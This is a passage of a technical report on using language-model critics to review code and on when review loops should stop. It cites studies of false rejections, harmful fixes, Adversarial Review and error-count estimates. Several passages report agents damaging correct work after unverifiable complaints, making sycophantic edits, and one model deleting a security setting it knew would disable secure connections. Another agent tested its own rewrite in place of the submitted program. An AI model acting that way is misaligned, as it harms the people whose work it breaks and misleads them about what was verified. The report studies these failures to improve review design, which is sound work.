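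The corrected rates may also be slightly too low, because Farrag mainly checked programs that a reviewer had rejected. Suppose 20 of 100 programs labelled correct are faulty, and a critic rejects 10 of the faulty ones and five of the 80 sound ones. Its actual false-rejection rate is 5 ÷ 80 = 6.3%. Checking only the rejected programs removes the 10 faulty ones among them but leaves the other 10 counted as correct, so the calculated rate is 5 ÷ 90 = 5.6%.

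Wrong labels can also distort the count of missed errors. Among the MBPP programs that did not compile, 28 were correct apart from their indentation, which the prompt told reviewers to ignore. A reviewer that followed this instruction and accepted one of them was counted as missing an error. In Mahmud's hardware study, six wrongly labelled pairs out of 120 accounted for half of the apparent missed errors.

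### What the proposed fixes did

When reviewers rejected buggy programs, their fixes passed the tests in 93.1% of cases, or 85.1% on the two strongest sets of tests. According to other models acting as judges, 99.5% of the explanations identified the actual fault.

Fixes to correct programs were riskier. Of 406 such fixes, 335 passed the tests, 50 failed and 21 did not run, so 17.5% did harm. Leaving out the programs that turned out to be defective raises the figure to 28.9% (35 of 121). Trusting the reviewer can also do harm in other work. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* that false accusations led agents to damage correct work in up to 60% of runs.

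The filter helped less with the newer models. It overturned 62 of 195 apparent false rejections of Python programs, or 32%, partly because many of the rest were valid complaints. Among rejections of programs without a confirmed defect, the filter overturned 30 of 58. It worked equally well when given only the examples printed in the requirements, so it did not depend on hidden tests.

Letting the reviewer run code is a less reliable check, because the reviewer may not run the submitted program. Farrag had OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 HumanEval programs with permission to run Python. It caught all 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct. It used commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own version and ran only that. Such a run can show that the new version works, but it is no evidence that the original was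 wrong. A critic should run the submitted program on the input it says fails.

### The trade-off in 100 programs

Suppose a critic reviews 100 programs, 10 of them buggy. At the rates from the checked labels, a critic asked only for a verdict would reject about 3.3 of the 90 correct programs (3.7%) and 9.9 of the 10 buggy ones (99.0%).

| Per 100 programs, 10 of them buggy | Verdict only | Explanation and fix |
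|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Buggy programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | 25% | 35% |
| Fixes that pass the tests | None requested | 9.2 |

The fuller prompt produces two extra false alarms and about nine working repairs. It is the better choice if the builder checks each complaint before acting on it. If the verdict alone decides whether the code goes ahead, the repairs don't help and the shorter prompt is better.

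At the original study's rates, by contrast, models asked for an explanation and a fix would reject about 55 of the 90 correct programs and nine of the 10 buggy ones, so 86% of their rejections would be wrong.

If only one program in 100 is buggy, a critic with the replication's rates rejects about 5.8 correct programs (99 × 5.9%) and about one buggy one, so 85% of its rejections are wrong. Its rejections therefore become less reliable as the builder's code improves, which matters for a loop that keeps reviewing repaired code.

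### What carries over to evaluation code

Evaluation code resembles these programs where it contains short functions with a clear definition, such as one that computes the RMSE. The replication's rates are a reasonable starting point for those functions. Running a proposed fix is also practical, since the builder can score the same model with the old and new code.

The filter's rules would need to change, though. Repairing the context window in AlphaLab's traffic code would not have changed the score of a normal run, so the filter would have removed a valid finding. Correcting the seasonal period in MASE does change the score, but running the code can't show which period is right. A builder can use a run to see whether a finding affects the current results, but should not reject a finding just because it leaves them unchanged.

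Leakage and lookahead bias are further from what these studies tested. The reviewers had a written requirement for each function, but whether a backtest is correct may depend on when a supplier released its data, and that date may not be recorded anywhere.

The low missed-error rate is especially unlikely to carry over because many of the bugs were deliberate changes to correct programs, which can be easier to spot than natural mistakes. On 42 hardware designs, Mahmud's models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers checked programs whose authors had already missed the faults, and often accepted most of the wrong programs. A catch rate measured by planting errors in evaluation code will therefore probably be too high.

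The prompts also offered "correct" as an ordinary answer, whereas a developer might just tell a critic to find problems. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared a single review by GPT-5.2 with a version that went back over the code to look for missed bugs. On 174 real code changes, the second version found 33% of the known bugs instead of 27%, about 10 more. But the share of comments that were wrong, irrelevant or trivial rose from 16% to 34%. The second version also had more chances to comment, so the instruction to look for missed bugs may not explain the whole increase.

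The closest evidence for evaluation code is the earlier experiment with trading backtests, in which better instructions eliminated DeepSeek's false alarms. That effect is far larger than the one Jin and Chen found when they asked for a fix. AlphaLab's critic can answer "PASS" and has a list of faults to look for, which should help, but its developers have not measured how often it rejects correct code.

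Anyone who measures this will need people to check the labels by examining the programs that the critic rejects and a random sample of those it accepts. Without that sample, a fault in an accepted program would count as evidence that the critic was right.

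## Adversarial Review and the iteration cap: deciding when to stop

Critics raise false alarms, so a builder, critic and tester loop that stops only when the critic has nothing left to report can continue after the code is correct. Each false alarm may then prompt a repair that breaks the code. Capping the number of rounds limits this damage, and other stopping rules can reduce it further.

### How long correct code waits for a clean review

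Suppose the code is correct, the builder doesn't change it, and each review produces at least one complaint with probability *f*. The expected number of reviews until the first one with no complaints is 1/(1 − *f*).

The value of *f* depends on how much there is to complain about. In Farrag's replication, critics that had to explain and fix what they rejected objected to 5.9% of correct functions. If a program has 20 functions and the critic judges each independently, then *f* = 1 − 0.941²⁰ ≈ 0.70, and the expected number of reviews is 3.4. There is a 17% chance that the critic is still complaining after five reviews. Longer programs wait much longer:

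| Functions | Chance of a complaint per review | Expected reviews until a clean one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 70% | 3.4 |
| 50 | 95% | 21 |
| 100 | 99.8% | about 440 |

The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent across functions and across reviews. If some reviews are more prone to false alarms than others, the false alarms cluster and *f* is lower. In the extreme case, where a review flags either every function or none, *f* is only 5.9%.

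Repeated reviews of the same code are not independent either, so a wrongly rejected function takes longer to be accepted. Of 167 rejections that Farrag's reviewers gave to programs labelled correct, only 28 became acceptances when the same reviewer judged the program again. If every further review had that chance of accepting, a rejected function would need about six more reviews on average, whereas an independent review would nearly always accept it at the next attempt. Some of those programs were faulty despite the label, so false alarms probably persist less often than these figures suggest.

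The critic's instructions matter even more, because a critic that must always report something has *f* = 1 and never gives a clean review. Hogan and colleagues give a similar reason for AlphaLab's cap, although they found that 5 to 10 iterations were enough for the serious problems.

Waiting for a clean review also produces needless repairs. With 20 functions, each review raises an average of 20 × 5.9% = 1.18 false alarms, so the expected 3.4 reviews raise about four. In Farrag's replication, 28.9% of the fixes to correct programs failed the tests or did not run. If the builder made four such fixes without checking them, about one would introduce a fault, although a later review or test might catch it.

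A clean review can also stop the loop too early. If only one error remains, and the critic catches it half the time and raises no false alarms, the loop has a 50% chance of stopping at the first review without fixing it.

### Agents often change correct work when someone complains

Several experiments from 2026 show that agents often change work that is already correct. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports about problems that someone had already fixed. The right response was to leave the program unchanged, but the agents made undesirable changes in 35% to 65% of cases, not counting changes to tests and documentation.

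*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 3,559 pieces of unneeded code in agents' repairs and found that 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising an error on certain inputs. Such changes are not always harmful, but in evaluation code they can easily alter a score.

Mao and colleagues studied what happens when the complaint is hard to check. In each of their 365 tasks, an agent had verifiably correct work and then encountered a claim, in a message, file or note, that the work had caused a problem. The facts needed to check the claim were on another system that the agent could not reach. The best response was to keep the work and ask for evidence. The share of runs in which the agent damaged the work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

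In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement certificate and that deleting the setting would disable secure connections, but it deleted the setting anyway. A builder could make the same kind of mistake by acting on a complaint it cannot check, such as one about when a supplier released a figure.

Mao and colleagues told agents not to reverse or delete verified work without new evidence that the agents could check themselves. This rule reduced the share of damaging runs across two models from 41.9% to 13.2%. However, all the accusations in these tasks were false, so the experiment does not show how often the rule would make an agent ignore a real fault.

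*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) tested how coding agents respond to mistaken and valid complaints. Before answering a critic, the agents recorded which claims about their program they had tested. Without this record, they made an unnecessary edit after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. Keeping the record reduced this to 23% to 50%. With one model, agents given simpler rules to stand firm left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports, whereas the agent that kept a record tried to fix all 11.

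Running the code helps too. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compared two ways of revising a program once, using seven models and three benchmarks. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own program, made results worse in 16 of the 21 model-benchmark combinations. Self-Debug, which gives the model the program's execution results, improved results in 16 and made them worse in none. Farrag also cites a 2026 study by Kim in which self-refinement without running the code broke programs that had passed their tests.

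### Why later rounds achieve less

A simple model shows how repairs limit what the loop can achieve. Suppose each round removes a share *p* of the errors, and its repairs add *b* new ones on average. If *E* errors are present before a round, the expected number afterwards is (1 − *p*)*E* + *b*. After *k* rounds, starting from *E*₀ errors, it is

*b*/*p* + (*E*₀ − *b*/*p*)(1 − *p*)ᵏ

The second term shrinks towards zero, so the number of errors approaches *b*/*p*. At that point, each round adds as many errors as it removes. With *p* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1, the limit is 0.2 errors.

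| Rounds | Expected errors left | Removed by the latest round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | – |
| 1 | 4.10 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 2.15 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The first five rounds remove more than 7.5 errors, and the next five remove less than 0.25 in total. If the code starts with no errors, five rounds leave it with an expected 0.19 errors.

The model assumes that every error is equally easy to find, which is too optimistic. If the critic can never find one of the eight errors, the expected number left is 1.41 after five rounds and 1.21 after ten. More rounds with the same critic won't find that error, but a different critic or a test might.

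Real repair loops also make most of their progress early. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* followed three models through ten attempts to repair their own programs, and 53% of the total improvement came at the first attempt. In about 38% of the cases that never recovered, the model repeated the same wrong program for all ten attempts. Showing the model its full history of attempts did not improve the recovery rate.

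Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, give a formula for when another revision is likely to do harm. Let *q* be the probability that the code is correct now, α the chance that a revision repairs wrong code, and β the chance that it breaks correct code. The change in *q* is

(1 − *q*)α − *q*β

This is negative when *q* is above α/(α + β). The formula explains why the same kind of review helped one writer and hurt the other in the code reviews by Xiang and colleagues.

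| Review | Wrong drafts repaired | Correct drafts broken | Review does harm if *q* is above | Actual *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 reviews GPT-5.5 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 93% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 reviews Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 71% | 91% |

After Claude's review, 90% of GPT-5.5's programs were correct, still below 93%, so a second review by Claude would help if it worked as well as the first. But Claude has already missed or introduced the remaining errors, so it would probably repair a smaller share of them. If that share fell from 79% to below about 52%, the second review would break more programs than it repaired.

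Gao and colleagues observed such a decline when they forced a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to keep revising its programs. The share of correct programs fell from 82.0% after one revision to 67.3% after two. Over the same step, the share that had been correct at some point rose to 84.7%, so the second revision broke programs that had been correct. Newer models may break fewer programs, and a real loop need not force a revision, but any loop can avoid this loss by keeping the last version that passed its checks.

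Outdated findings also cause damage. In one program, the model corrected a letter shift from 12 to 4, then received a test report about the earlier version and changed the shift back to 12. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, damaged correct code in 34 of 135 revisions when the report described an earlier version, compared with 4 of 135 when it described the current version. A loop should therefore record which version each finding concerns and discard or recheck the finding after an edit.

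### Adversarial Review

A more direct way to prevent needless repairs is to challenge the critic's findings before the builder acts on them. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, ICML 2026) adds a second agent to do this. The paper calls the two agents the reviewer and the critic, but its reviewer does the same job as AlphaLab's critic, so this section calls them the critic and the challenger.

1. The builder writes a plan or a program and then leaves it unchanged during the review.
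2. The critic reviews it and ends with "APPROVE" or "NEEDS_CHANGES".
3. The challenger checks whether each finding is a real bug and whether the critic has missed any. It ends with "AGREE" or "DISAGREE".
4. If the challenger disagrees, the critic revises its review and the challenger checks it again. They have at most five such exchanges.
5. Once they agree, the builder edits its work and the review starts again on the new version.
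6. The process ends when the critic finds nothing wrong at its first attempt and the challenger agrees immediately.

Separating discussion of the findings from edits to the code is useful because only the edits can damage anything. A developer can allow several exchanges about a finding and set a much lower limit on edits. In their experiment on real software projects, Qiu and Gill allowed two passes through the editing loop for the plan and two for the code.

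The sixth step partly defeats the purpose, though. If the critic raises a false alarm and the challenger refutes it, the code still goes back for editing because the review was not clean at the first attempt. In the earlier example with 20 functions, suppose the challenger refutes 80% of false alarms. The expected number of reviews would fall from 3.4 to 1.3 if the loop could stop once no finding survived, but under the first-attempt rule it would stay at 3.4 or more. A better rule would accept the code as soon as the two agents agree that nothing needs changing.

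#### False agreement and the third verdict

The challenger sometimes agreed too easily. In one case, the critic reported one real bug and several doubtful ones, and the challenger accepted them all and added another. In a second case, the critic approved a change that contained a bug. The challenger raised the problem, but gave in when the critic dismissed it without citing any code.

Qiu and Gill responded by replacing the challenger's two verdicts with three:

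- **AGREE:** the critic keeps all its findings.
- **DISAGREE_EVIDENCE:** the challenger cites code that contradicts a finding, and the critic corrects or drops it.
- **DISAGREE_CONCERN:** the challenger doubts a finding but has no code to disprove it. The critic must then cite code that confirms the finding, or code that refutes it and drop it.

Suppose the critic reports that a program rescales its columns with the test rows included. If an earlier line removes those rows, the challenger can cite that line as evidence for disagreeing. But if the agents disagree about when a supplier released a figure, there may be no relevant code for either to cite. The rules don't cover that case, and the agents need the supplier's documentation or a person who knows the data.

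#### Results

Qiu and Gill used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every agent and tested the method on three benchmarks. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and SWE-bench Verified contains real bugs to fix. On SWE-PRBench, agents only review code changes, and the F1 score measures how well their comments match those of human reviewers. MARS, the most elaborate of the other methods, has three critics that work separately and a fourth agent that combines their reports.

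| Method | LiveCodeBench (105 problems) | SWE-PRBench F1 (100 changes) | SWE-bench Verified (500 bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | – | 71.6% |
| Self-Refine | 77% | – | – |
| One critic | 77% | 0.495 | – |
| Two separate critics | 75% | 0.503 | – |
| MARS | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Adversarial Review, two verdicts | 87% | 0.457 | 75.2% |
| Adversarial Review, three verdicts | – | 0.533 | – |

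Adversarial Review scored highest on each benchmark, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. On LiveCodeBench, it led MARS by about five problems, which could easily be chance. The paper also reports MARS's score inconsistently, as 82% in the results table and 85% in the text. On SWE-bench Verified, Adversarial Review fixed 18 more bugs than the agent without review, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. That difference of 3.6 points would be only 1.3 standard errors if the two results came from independent samples. Both methods attempted the same bugs, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than that.

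The gain from the third verdict may be partly specific to the 100 SWE-PRBench changes on which it was measured, because Qiu and Gill found the two failures on those same changes and revised the prompts in response. They did not use the three-verdict version on the other two benchmarks, so its effect on finished code is unknown.

The challenger also failed to prevent some needless edits. One SWE-bench task asked for an extra option when writing tables. The agent without a review made a small change that passed the tests. In Adversarial Review, the critic asked what would happen if someone used the reading function separately. The challenger did not object that this was outside the task. The builder then rewrote part of the reading code, and the result failed. But in another task, the critic accepted a repair that treated only the symptom of a bug in a plotting library, and the challenger's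 objection led to the only repair that passed.

Qiu and Gill suggest that a future version should check whether a finding is within the task. For evaluation code, this could mean asking whether the fault would change a score, expose the answers or break a setting that someone might use.

### Rules that need less agreement

A loop can also stop when no blocking finding remains, even if the critic still has minor comments. If only one false alarm in ten is serious enough to block, the chance of a blocking false alarm in the 20-function example falls from 70% to 11% per review, and the expected number of reviews falls to 1.1. AlphaLab uses a version of this rule, sending code to the tester once the critic has no critical issues.

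The rule works only if the critic judges severity well, which Anthropic's evaluator did not always do. Fixed categories would leave less to the critic's judgment, since leakage, lookahead bias and a wrong main metric would always count as blocking.

Requiring a failing test for each finding is stricter. The critic or tester must supply an input on which the code gives the wrong result, and the builder changes nothing until it has run that test. This would prevent many needless repairs. Gloaguen and colleagues found that telling agents to reproduce a problem before repairing it reduced unnecessary changes, but when a bug was only partly fixed, the agents tended to leave the rest of it. The requirement would also miss some serious errors that pass every practical test, such as a wrong release date.

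It therefore makes sense to require the critic to support each finding with a failing test, or with a specific source if no test is possible. For example, if the critic reports that a figure came out later than the release date assumed in the program, it should cite the publisher's release calendar. A finding with neither should stay on a list of open questions and not trigger an edit.

A separate model can also decide when to stop. *LoopArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 80 long programming tasks. After each stretch of work, a controller model read a summary and either gave the coding agent its next instruction or ended the run. With the best controller, 36.25% of runs succeeded. That figure depends on the coding agent's ability as well as on the stopping decisions, but it gives little reason to trust a controller without an iteration cap.

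### Estimating how many errors remain

None of these rules estimates how many errors the critic has missed. Planting known errors in copies of the code can provide an estimate. If the critic finds seven of ten planted errors, its estimated catch rate is 70%. If it then finds seven real errors in the original, the likely total is 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10, which leaves about three undetected.

Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 40% to 89%, which corresponds to between one and eleven missed errors. The measured catch rate is probably also too high, since planted errors are often easy to find. In the same exercise, the developer can measure *f* directly by including several copies of code that people have checked carefully, which avoids assuming that false alarms are independent. Planting errors is most useful before a campaign, for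 choosing a critic and setting the cap.

The overlap between two critics' findings provides another estimate. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations from the number of marked animals they catch again.

Suppose two critics review the same version without seeing each other's reports. After a person or a test has confirmed the findings, the first critic has six real errors, the second has five, and three appear on both lists. The second critic found three of the first one's six errors, so its catch rate appears to be 50%. If it found all errors at that rate, its five errors are half the total:

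estimated total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) ÷ errors found by both = (6 × 5) ÷ 3 = 10

Together, the critics found 6 + 5 − 3 = 8 different errors, so an estimated two remain. A loop could continue until this estimate falls below a chosen limit.

With counts this small, one shared error more or less changes the estimate a lot. If the two lists had shared two errors instead of three, the estimate would have been 15 in total, and with four shared errors it would have been 7.5. False alarms also distort it. If each critic's list also contained two false alarms that the other did not report, the formula would give (8 × 7) ÷ 3 ≈ 19, so someone must confirm the findings before the formula is used.

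The method also assumes that the critics' successes are independent, which is rarely true. If there are six easy errors and six hard ones, and both critics find all the easy errors and none of the hard ones, the formula estimates a total of (6 × 6) ÷ 6 = 6 errors. This wrongly implies that the critics have found every error, when they have missed six. A large overlap is therefore weak evidence that few errors remain, though a small overlap is still a useful warning that many do.

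Joint approval is also weaker evidence when checkers share blind spots. Gao and colleagues write the chance that two checkers both accept a wrong program as *a*₁*a*₂ + *D*, where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are their separate acceptance rates and *D* measures how far their mistakes coincide. If each accepts 20% of wrong programs and their mistakes are independent, 4% of wrong programs pass both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.34, which *SynthAVE* measured between model families on product labels, about 9% pass both.

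### When the loop reaches the cap

A cap limits how long the loop runs and how many edits it makes. Reaching it doesn't show whether the code is correct, because the developer chose the number before anyone had seen the code. In the earlier model, an average of 0.44 errors remain after five rounds. If the remaining errors follow a Poisson distribution, about 36% of loops would leave at least one error after five rounds, and 19% after ten.

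AlphaLab's loop ends when all tests pass or when it reaches the cap. These are very different results, so the system should record which one occurred, along with any findings still open. Minor findings need not delay the experiments, but an unresolved report of leakage or a wrong main metric should delay them. Resolving such a report first usually takes less time and compute than running 50 experiments on a faulty score.

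When a serious finding is still open at the cap, the following steps are reasonable:

1. **Stop editing** and restore the last version that passed the tests, since the latest version may contain a failed repair. The open finding may apply to this version too.
2. **Run the test most likely to settle the finding.** For suspected lookahead bias, this is the test that changes future prices.
3. **Use a safe alternative if it costs little.** If nobody can establish whether a price was available in time, the builder can delay that input by a day. This may make the forecasts slightly worse, but it removes the possible leak.
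4. **Otherwise, ask a person** and keep the experiments on hold. The person needs the exact version of the code, the finding, the builder's reply and the test results.

Under Qiu and Gill's general instructions, the agents similarly refer a disagreement to the user after seven exchanges. Their SWE-bench version had no user to ask, so it stopped at its limit and submitted whatever code it had. That is acceptable on a benchmark, where hidden tests then score the result, but evaluation code gets no such check afterward.
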